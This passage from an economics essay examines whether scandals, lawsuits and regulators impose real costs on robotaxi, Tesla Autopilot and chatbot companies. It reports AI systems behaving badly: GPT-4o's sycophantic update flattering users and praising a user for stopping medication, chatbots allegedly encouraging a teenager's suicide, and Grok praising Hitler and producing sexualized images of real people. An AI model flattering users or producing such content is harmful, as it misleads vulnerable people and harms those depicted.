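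The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a car entering a closed lane had a 10% chance of hitting something each time, the chance of eleven incidents without a collision would still be 31% (0.9^11). So Waymo's clean record in October and November is compatible with a risk that would be unacceptable on a road where people are working on foot.

Software failures are also more likely than human errors to happen together. On 18 May, seven cars misread the same cones in much the same way, which seven human drivers probably would not all have done. If Waymo's fleet grew from 4,488 cars to 20,000 and nothing else changed, it would have more than four times as many such incidents.

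Police often hold traffic back because of a hazard ahead that drivers can't see yet, such as a crash or debris. A car that ignores police may drive well for millions of ordinary miles and still be dangerous in the few minutes when obeying them matters most, and that danger will hardly show up in injury statistics until somebody dies.

The video may have hastened the order, but the order looks justified without it. Only a regulator could make this near miss costly for Waymo, because passengers had little reason to leave over a risk to road workers, and workers who haven't been hurt have no damages to claim.

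### Tesla's crashes and the Florida verdict

In 2015 Tesla introduced Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires drivers to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when neither he nor his Tesla braked for a truck crossing the highway. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

More deaths followed, and after a longer investigation NHTSA reported in April 2024 that drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. It blamed Tesla for automating much of the driving while doing little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, to add stronger warnings and checks through a software update. Crashes continued after the update, so NHTSA then opened an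 inquiry into whether it was adequate, much as the agency later did with Waymo's school-bus correction.

Tesla avoided a large court defeat until August 2025, when it lost a case over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

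The jury put the harm at $129 million and held McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, leaving Tesla to appeal.

The $243 million award is far more than the roughly $13 million that American regulators spend to prevent one death. But Tesla could have expected most crashes to cost it much less, since it had won earlier trials in California and settled other claims. If the award were the only payment for the 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA identified, it would come to about $19 million per crash. Nobody outside the company can calculate the true average, because the settlements are confidential and NHTSA's count is a minimum,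 but this rough figure suggests that even a very large verdict may not be excessive once one includes the crashes that never reach a jury.

California pursued Tesla over its advertising instead. In 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", since neither product could drive without supervision. An administrative judge agreed in late 2025 and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV delayed the suspension to give Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had kept the name "Autopilot" through more than three years of proceedings, but once a suspension was close, it dropped the name from its Californian marketing within about two months. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company.

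Tesla started its own robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. Passengers soon posted videos of driving errors, including a car in the wrong lane, and NHTSA asked the company for information. Tesla began removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. By then it had reported more than a dozen crashes to NHTSA, but it withheld the descriptions as confidential business information.

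### What buyers and investors did

Tesla delivered about 76,000 cars in 2016 and 1.81 million in 2023, so deaths involving Autopilot didn't stop its growth. Deliveries then fell to 1.79 million in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025. The fall began just after the big recall, but Tesla also had ageing models, more competition and a chief executive, Elon Musk, who was becoming more politically divisive.

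*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), by the Yale economists Gillingham, Kotchen, Levinsohn and Nalebuff, estimates that without Musk's political activities, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or at least a million more. The estimate is based on monthly registrations of new cars in each county. Rival makers of electric and hybrid cars gained some of the lost sales.

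That estimate doesn't rule out a safety effect, but it doesn't measure one. A comparison between Democratic and Republican counties would miss the effect of a recall that put off buyers equally everywhere. It would also count some of the safety effect as political if Democrats reacted more strongly to news of crashes because they already disliked Musk. There seems to be no good estimate of how many customers Tesla has lost over safety alone.

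Share prices are no clearer.

| News | Tesla shares, next price reaction | Wider market, same day |
|---|---|---|
| First American Autopilot death becomes public, 30 June 2016 | +2% | Little change |
| Recall of two million cars, 13 December 2023 | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| Robotaxi launch, 22 June 2025 | +8% | +1% |
| Florida verdict, 1 August 2025 | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| California's marketing decision, 16 December 2025 | −4.6% | −1.2% |

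The fall after California's decision stands out, but it followed a record high, came on a bad day for technology shares, and mostly reversed the next day. The verdict equalled about one four-thousandth of Tesla's market value, too little to detect in a share price that often moves by several per cent a day. The shares fell 14% on 5 June 2025, while Musk and President Trump were insulting each other in public, reducing Tesla's market value by about $150 billion, or some 600 times the verdict. Investors clearly could punish Tesla, but they hardly seem to have done so over crashes.

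### Why these companies survived

Waymo fared better than Cruise partly because it was more open with regulators. Waymo reported the Santa Monica crash within hours, while Cruise left the worst part of its own crash out of its written report. But Waymo isn't fully transparent either. The number of school-bus incidents in NHTSA's filing is confidential, as Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote workers.

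Tesla shows that poor disclosure doesn't always ruin a company. In the Florida case, the victims' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding the crashed car's data, which their own expert eventually recovered. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. The dispute may have contributed to the jury's anger, but unlike Cruise's silence, it didn't put a licence at risk.

Waymo also has richer and more patient backers than Cruise had. In February 2026, less than two weeks after the Santa Monica crash, it raised $16 billion from Alphabet and outside investors at a valuation of $126 billion. Investors probably cared less about Waymo's incidents than about its lead over its rivals, which Cruise's failure had helped to widen. Tesla has no parent company that could stop funding it, and its car sales cover the cost of its mistakes.

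The form of the penalty also matters. California closed only freeways to Waymo and left it with hundreds of thousands of weekly trips, so the company can spend months on a remedy while still operating. It has a clear incentive to find one because it gets the freeways back if it succeeds. Cruise's suspension, by contrast, stopped all its driverless driving in the state.

Tesla is also protected because somebody is usually behind the wheel. McGee admitted he had been looking for his phone, and the jury assigned him twice as much of the blame as Tesla. A company can expect to pay for only part of the harm if its customers share the fault, even when its design makes their inattention more likely. Having a driver to blame also makes each crash look like one person's mistake, which gives other customers less reason to distrust the car.

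Tesla gives up that protection when it sends out a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. It is also moving into a business that can require permits. Texas did not require a permit for driverless taxis when Tesla launched in Austin, but California requires one, and an agency that issues a permit can suspend it.

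## What have notorious failures cost chatbot makers?

Nobody needs a permit to offer a chatbot in the United States or most of Europe, so regulators can't easily take one off the market the way California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Most of the cost of a scandal has to come from customers who leave, investors who sell or courts that award damages. Economists have started to measure how much shareholders lose after AI failures, but several of the best-known incidents happened at companies that weren't publicly traded.

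### Share prices after AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures in AI services at listed companies, in what they describe as the first event study of such failures. The companies' share prices fell on average, with larger falls at smaller companies and in more recent years.

A bigger percentage fall in a company's value doesn't always mean a bigger loss in money. A failure that costs $50 million takes 5% off the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.0025% off one worth $2 trillion. Company size alone could explain much of the difference between small and large companies' percentage falls. That difference still matters for chatbots, because some of the most popular ones belong to the largest companies in the world.

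Song and her co-authors also found that shareholders lost most when an AI system was inaccurate, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. If investors were responding to the harm done, safety would probably come first. An inaccurate answer gives paying customers reason to think the product doesn't work, while the people an unfair system mistreats are often not its customers. The ranking fits Polinsky and Shavell's pizza parlour example.

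*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a far larger estimate. The five American financial firms in its sample had an average cumulative abnormal return of −21% shortly after AI incidents. That is worse than Johnson & Johnson's loss after the Tylenol poisonings, but it is a poor basis for predicting losses at a typical AI company. In a sample of five, a single collapse can produce an average this large, since four losses of 5% and one of 85% average 21%. The five firms also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than financial firms without incidents, so investors may have had other reasons to sell. Banks are also a poor guide to other businesses because their clients can withdraw their money within hours of losing confidence in them.

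Durongkadej and her colleagues found that shares in the rest of the financial industry fell 0.13% over three days, much less than bank shares commonly move in one day.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found smaller share-price reactions to incidents when the company had already disclosed the AI risks involved. As with car recalls, the share price may already have reflected part of the loss, in which case the company loses just as much in total, but some of it earlier. Or companies that disclose a risk may also manage it better and so have milder incidents.

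Some evidence suggests that investors mark down companies' shares for AI risks before any harm occurs. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, low scorers' shares did 4 percentage points worse than high scorers', after allowing for how much AI might raise each company's productivity. Scores on social matters, particularly data privacy and security, accounted for most of the gap.

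This would support the reputational argument, because a company with careless data practices would suffer for them before anyone got hurt. But ChatGPT's release was a single event, and any other news in those two weeks that hurt low-scoring companies would have produced the same gap.

### Bad publicity and withdrawn chatbots

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents for *RealHarm* and kept the 68 for which they could find the harmful conversation or a large part of it. In 87% of these cases, they judged the most serious consequence for the company running the chatbot to be damage to its reputation. It was legal liability in just over 10% and financial loss in only two cases.

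However, "damage to reputation" in this study mostly means bad publicity. Le Jeune and colleagues rated an incident as severe if major international media covered it critically, whether or not the company lost customers. So the 87% doesn't measure how often reputational damage reduced companies' profits.

In 69% of the study's 68 cases, the company changed nothing about how the chatbot operated. Companies patched the system in 19% of cases and shut it down in 12%, or about eight cases. Since all 68 incidents were public, the proportion of all failures that lead to any change is probably lower than 31%.

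Several of the organizations that shut down a chatbot could easily do without it. The parcel company DPD disabled the AI part of its customer-service chatbot in 2024 after it swore at a customer, and deliveries continued. An American eating-disorder charity withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after it gave dieting advice. Microsoft took its experimental chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, when it began posting racist messages. OpenAI would lose much more by shutting down ChatGPT, which brings in most of its revenue.

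### Google's two embarrassments

The best-known cases differ a good deal in what the company lost and in who made it act.

| Incident | Visible loss to the company | How long it lasted | What prompted a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard makes an error in an advertisement, February 2023 | Nearly 8% of Alphabet's market value | Three months at most | Press and investors |
| Google's Gemini draws inaccurate historical figures, February 2024 | 5.4% of Alphabet's market value, and one feature | A month for the shares, six for the feature | Users' complaints |
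| OpenAI's GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | None | None | Users' complaints |
| The Raine family sues OpenAI, August 2025 | Legal costs, total unknown | Continuing | Lawsuit |
| Families sue Character.AI, from October 2024 | Open-ended chats with minors, and undisclosed settlements | Continuing | Courts and regulators |
| xAI's Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | A federal purchasing deal | Under three months | Public outcry |
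| Grok makes sexualized images of real people, January 2026 | Access to three countries, and some image features | About three weeks at most for the countries | Governments |

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake two days later. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion, according to *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023).

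Nobody was hurt, and a wrong answer about astronomy can't have done $100 billion of harm. The error probably didn't cause the whole fall either. TechCentral also blamed a company event that "failed to dazzle" and a fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which announced that same week that it would build ChatGPT into its Bing search engine (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). Investors seem to have taken the mistake as a sign that Google was behind in a race that threatened its search business.

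Alphabet's shares recovered after Google presented new AI tools in May, rising 12% within about a week. Fortune (2023) put the gain at $160 billion, well above February's loss. A Google spokesperson had said in February that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing. But investors came back because Google had more AI products to sell, so the episode gave the company a reason to release products quickly as well as to check their accuracy.

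A year later, users noticed that Gemini, Bard's successor, was drawing historical figures as the wrong race, including German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024. Over the following days, Alphabet's shares fell 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 0.3% in Fox Business' comparison, so if Alphabet's shares normally moved in line with the market, about $92 billion of the loss was abnormal.

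The worry was again about competition. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* quoted an analyst who warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI", which would help its rivals. The shares regained their earlier price within four weeks, helped by a report that Apple might put Gemini on the iPhone. Google did not let Gemini draw people again until late August, and then only for some paying users. It evidently thought the feature needed more work, even though the share price had already recovered.

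### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon found that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. It praised absurd business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, congratulated a user on giving up prescribed medication. Customers complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, sooner than any regulator could have made it do so.

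But customers had also helped to create the problem. OpenAI later said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may favour agreeable answers. Users in trials before the launch seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

The episode did no visible damage to the business. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million at the end of March to 700 million in early August. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $10 billion in June, nearly double the figure six months earlier.

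Customers protested more strongly in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Unlike the cheated buyers in Klein and Leffler's model, these customers threatened to leave because OpenAI had taken away a product that critics considered dangerous.

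### The Raine lawsuit and the ones that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

On the day the Raines filed their lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls, which it released about a month later. The US Federal Trade Commission did not open its inquiry into chatbots and children until September, so OpenAI seems to have responded first to the lawsuit and the publicity around it.

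Customers and investors did not visibly punish OpenAI. It reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. That month, its employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March. In February 2026, new investors valued the company at $730 billion, excluding their investment.

ChatGPT's users can leave quickly. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, just after the government had fallen out with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled the next day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. This was not necessarily a serious loss, since one day's uninstalls can be a tiny fraction of a huge user base. But there is no public sign that the Raine lawsuit caused even a loss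 of that size. Tesla's customers, similarly, seem to have reacted more to Elon Musk's politics than to crashes.

The legal costs are still growing. Washenko's *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (2026) described one new case in June. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered another, brought by a mother over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October. By December OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

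If OpenAI lost all 33 cases and had to pay $243 million in each, the amount the Florida jury awarded against Tesla, it would owe about $8 billion. That would hurt the company but not come close to ruining it. The total is more than half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, but only about 1% of what investors thought the company was worth in February 2026.

State governments could be more expensive opponents, because they can seek penalties for many violations at once and court orders that change the product. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August.

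The argument about notorious failures depends on each one standing out, which is becoming less true of chatbots. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, added nine entries about chatbots and self-harm, delusion or similar dangers between February and April 2026. It added another 11 in a similar category over the next three months. Atherton warns that these counts partly reflect what the database's researchers were looking for, so they don't show that harm is becoming more frequent. But a twentieth case probably shocks people less than the first, though it costs about as much to defend in court. If so, OpenAI's losses will depend increasingly on judges and juries.

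### Character.AI gives up its younger users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to one of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Google had recently hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

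The company added warnings and a separate model for teenagers, but kept its service open to them for another year. Meanwhile, in May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued in September, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies.

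In October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The ban took full effect on 25 November, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Customers played little visible part in this. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when Garcia sued and about the same number a year later. ChatGPT grew rapidly over the same period, so Character.AI's lack of growth is consistent with some reputational loss. But Character.AI had also lost its founders and faced new competitors.

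Banning minors probably cost Character.AI little in the short run. The company said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, and it expected to be earning about $50 million a year by the end of 2025. If minors had paid as much as adults, the ban would have cost it at most $5 million a year. Teenagers probably pay less, although some would have become paying adults. American regulators will spend about $13 million to prevent a death, and by that standard the ban would have been worth its cost to society if it prevented one death every two and a half years. Yet Character.AI adopted it only after more than a year of litigation.

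Of these cases, Character.AI comes closest to what the reputational argument predicts. The small company substantially changed its only product after a scandal, though most of the pressure came from courts and regulators.

### Grok's two scandals

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in a series of antisemitic posts on Musk's social network, X. xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts, removed that instruction and apologized, blaming a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours.

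Six days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same limit it gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had been about to include Grok in a deal and dropped it because of the posts, *Wired* reported. In late September the agency signed a deal that let each federal agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. At that price, the delay can hardly have cost xAI any revenue, though free or nearly free trials may lead to more valuable contracts later.

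The second scandal harmed many more people. Around the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. According to Atherton, the women whose images users had it sexualize included Renée Good, who had just been killed in Minneapolis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

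xAI's first restriction, on 9 January 2026, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics pointed out that this turned the abuse into a premium feature. Governments then acted within days of each other. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and so did California's attorney general. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days. All three countries had restored access by early February, after assurances from the company.

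App stores could have imposed a much larger penalty. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until xAI fixed the problem, which would have cut off new customers on nearly every phone. Both companies kept the apps available. They may have pressured xAI in private, but xAI would not have lost any customers over a threat it could settle quietly.

The scandal did not deter investors either. On 6 January, in the middle of it, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion. Investors had presumably committed most of the money before the images became news, but they did not pull out. The following month SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of xAI's market value.

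Grok's popularity even seems to have grown. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from about 14% in December to nearly 18% in January. Heavy promotion on X may explain the rise, and the scandal may have slowed it. Some people may also have come because Grok would make the kind of pictures that caused the scandal. Those customers had no reason to leave over the failure, so any loss to the company had to come from others, such as the women in the pictures and the governments that took their side.

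### Why small losses would be hard to detect

These companies may have lost more than the public figures show, partly because most recorded AI incidents involved no company whose share price could be studied. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected from public databases, 6,771 involved no company registered with America's stock-market regulator. OpenAI appeared in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

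Private valuations are a poor substitute for public share prices. A company may sell shares only once or twice a year, usually to investors who are keen to buy, and the change in price reflects everything that has happened since the last sale. If the Raine lawsuit took $20 billion off OpenAI's value while new customers and products added $220 billion, the valuation would still have risen from $300 billion to $500 billion.

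OpenAI and Character.AI had no listed shares that could fall. Alphabet did, but it was worth about $1.8 trillion when Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, so a lawsuit that cost it $1 billion would have moved its shares by less than 0.06%. The two falls that stood out happened because investors feared for Google's search business, which was worth far more than Bard or Gemini at the time. So the table doesn't show that investors care about an astronomy error but not about deaths.

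Rapid growth also hides customer losses. From the end of March to early August 2025, ChatGPT's user base grew by about 8% a month. If a scandal had permanently driven away 5% of its users, growth at that rate would have replaced them in less than three weeks. Outsiders would probably never have noticed, because OpenAI publishes its user numbers only every few months and usually rounds them to the nearest hundred million.

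Other news about AI also moves share prices. In February 2026, Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) described how commentary alone could affect companies' shares, and quoted an adviser's warning that such stories spread across whole industries. Share prices moved much more in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off.

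An event study can subtract the market's movement, but not perfectly. Suppose a researcher estimates that a company's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the Nasdaq. On 5 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the shares should have fallen 8.25%, slightly more than Alphabet's shares fell after the Bard error. If the true figure was 1.3%, the predicted fall would be 7.15%. That error of 1.1 percentage points is nearly as large as the average first-day loss after a fatal airline crash.

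The companies know more than outsiders do. OpenAI can see how many people cancel each day and what reasons they give, so a loss too small for researchers to find could still influence its managers. But the public figures rule out a collapse like Tylenol's, because a loss of six out of every seven ChatGPT users would have shown up even in numbers rounded to the nearest hundred million.

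## Which harms cost the firm little or nothing?

Drivers punished BP only mildly for its oil spill, and riders had no strong reason to leave Cruise after one of its cars hurt a pedestrian. Larger samples of corporate wrongdoing also show that firms lose trust when they wrong the people they do business with, but lose little beyond what courts and regulators make them pay when the victims are strangers.

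### Customers and strangers

Pollution mostly hurts people who live near a factory and may never have bought anything from its owner. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares what companies paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs with what their shareholders lost when the news came out. According to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148.

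Share prices did fall, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so almost none of the loss can be attributed to reputation. Companies with larger penalties also lost more. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. For more recent violations, they found that share prices fell less, even though the average legal penalty had risen, and that there was still no significant reputational loss.

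British financial regulation made reputational losses easier to isolate than they were for Boeing. In most countries, news of misconduct comes out in stages, but until about 2011 Britain's Financial Services Authority usually announced a case only after finishing it, and stated the fine and any compensation in the same announcement. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used this practice to study those losses in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They started with 341 enforcement announcements by the authority and the London Stock Exchange, and kept 40 after dropping those about individuals or unlisted companies and those where the news had leaked or other events had affected the share price.

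| | Wrongs against customers or investors | Wrongs against third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Typical misconduct | Mis-selling, misleading advertisements, late announcements | Weak checks on money laundering, market manipulation, unreported trades |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Fine and compensation, as a share of company value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
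| Reputational loss, as a share of company value | 2.31% | None detected |

Fourteen cases are too few for a precise average, and the third-party figures are compatible with a reputational loss of nearly 2%. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. It shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points once Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, industry, the size of the payment and whether the case came after the start of the financial crisis.

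The two kinds of misconduct differ in more than their victims. Seven of the 14 third-party cases were failures to report trades properly, which investors may have dismissed as paperwork. Regulators evidently took them more seriously, since fines for third-party wrongs averaged a larger share of company value than fines for wrongs against customers and investors.

When a failure hurts only third parties, R in the condition L = d × (R + F) is close to zero, so almost all of the incentive has to come from F. Armour and his co-authors concluded in a VoxEU article that regulators should penalize wrongs against third parties much more heavily than wrongs against customers.

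Many people harmed by AI are strangers in this sense, such as a job applicant whom an employer's screening program wrongly rejects. The employer may never find out that it missed a good candidate, and the applicant may not know that a program made the decision.

### Stolen data

A firm that harms its customers may not lose much either. When hackers steal personal data from a company, most of the victims are often its customers, yet economists disagree about whether its share price falls much.

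*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies' shares lost about 0.8% on average over three days, roughly what earlier researchers had found. That loss is at least weakly significant under ordinary statistical tests, but those tests treat every incident as independent evidence. Companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to be similar, so their shares move together. Share prices also swing more than usual around bad news. After correction for both problems, the average loss was no longer distinguishable from zero.

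The corrected results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2% to a small gain. Data thefts cost more than other incidents, about 1.3% of company value. The average loss per theft was $1.9 billion, but a few giant companies raised that figure, and the median was $105 million.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covered 776 incidents over the same years and did find a clear effect. American companies lost an average of $309 million on the day of the news and twice that over three days. The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because smaller losses are easier to detect in a larger sample and the two teams chose their incidents differently.

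Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found larger losses when the company had not suffered an attack before, and when influential outlets such as CNN carried the story. The finding on media coverage supports the idea that publicity makes a failure more expensive, though influential outlets presumably choose the more serious attacks to cover. Severity matters too in ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), which reports a significant and lasting fall in share prices across 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people.

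Share prices may not reflect the full cost of a cyber attack. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) compared the quarterly accounts of 338 attacked companies with those of similar companies in the same industries. In the year after an attack, the attacked companies spent more, borrowed more and earned less than the others. After data thefts they invested in repairs and better systems, while ransomware, which locks a company out of its own files until it pays, mostly interrupted business.

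So a company can suffer real costs that barely affect its share price, and these give it some reason to improve its security. But they may not match its customers' losses. Someone whose stolen details are used for fraud two years later will rarely know which company to blame.

### What companies warn their investors about

Nobody has yet measured how much profit companies lose from each kind of AI harm. Allmendinger and colleagues studied this indirectly by looking at which harms companies warn investors about. American law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies should therefore mention in their filings any kind of harm that threatens their profit, but they can leave out harms that fall entirely on other people.

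Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to sort 9,001 AI incidents, and the AI risks mentioned in 328 companies' filings, into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. The models' labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after, so the researchers could check whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it did so in its next report.

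For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. The incident counts as disclosed because Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

| Incidents | Type of risk never disclosed |
|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 50% |
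| System failures, including errors and attacks on the AI itself | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Harm to individuals or organizations | 41% |
| Harm to a group of people | 53% |
| Harm to society, whatever the cause | 78% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 98% |

The filings therefore covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of the harms in the last row. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Even when they disclosed a risk of malfunction, they often described it only as a danger to themselves, as they did for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety and reliability.

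A company that lists many risks will cover some incidents by luck. Allmendinger and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. Companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of the harms in the last row by luck alone, but they actually did so for 1%.

The result depends somewhat on the categories. With seven broad types of risk instead of 24, the undisclosed share in the last row falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to public information. The share for system failures stays at 33%, so a much narrower gap remains.

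Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of cost, because companies can leave out harms that cost them money. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon presumably lost some money, but it mentioned no harm from AI in its filings before or after the accident. The accident was probably too small to interest investors in a company of that size.

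Companies can also warn of harms that have cost them nothing. They added a new type of AI risk to their warnings 972 times, 94% of them in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT made AI famous. Only 6% of those additions followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Most companies seem to have updated their warnings because AI was getting so much attention, whether or not they had suffered a loss.

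This makes the near-silence about harm to society more informative. Listing a risk takes little effort and gives some protection against shareholder lawsuits, so companies have reason to list anything that might plausibly cost them money. If they leave out a whole class of harms year after year, they probably don't expect to pay for them.

The study is a weaker guide to the leading chatbot makers because it excludes private companies such as OpenAI. Anthropic filed in October 2026, too late to be included. The incident databases rely on news coverage, so the 9,001 incidents leave out harms that no journalist reported, which are probably the ones that cost companies least.

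### One face and many numbers

A harm that reaches the news may still get attention out of proportion to its size. In experiments published in 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity working in Africa. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about millions of people short of food. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, those who read the statistics gave $1.14, and those who got both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations.

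Later evidence is weaker. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined the results of 41 studies and found only a small average effect, which was clearest when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to repeat the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. One identified victim probably does move people more than a statistic in some circumstances, but much less dependably than the original experiments suggested.

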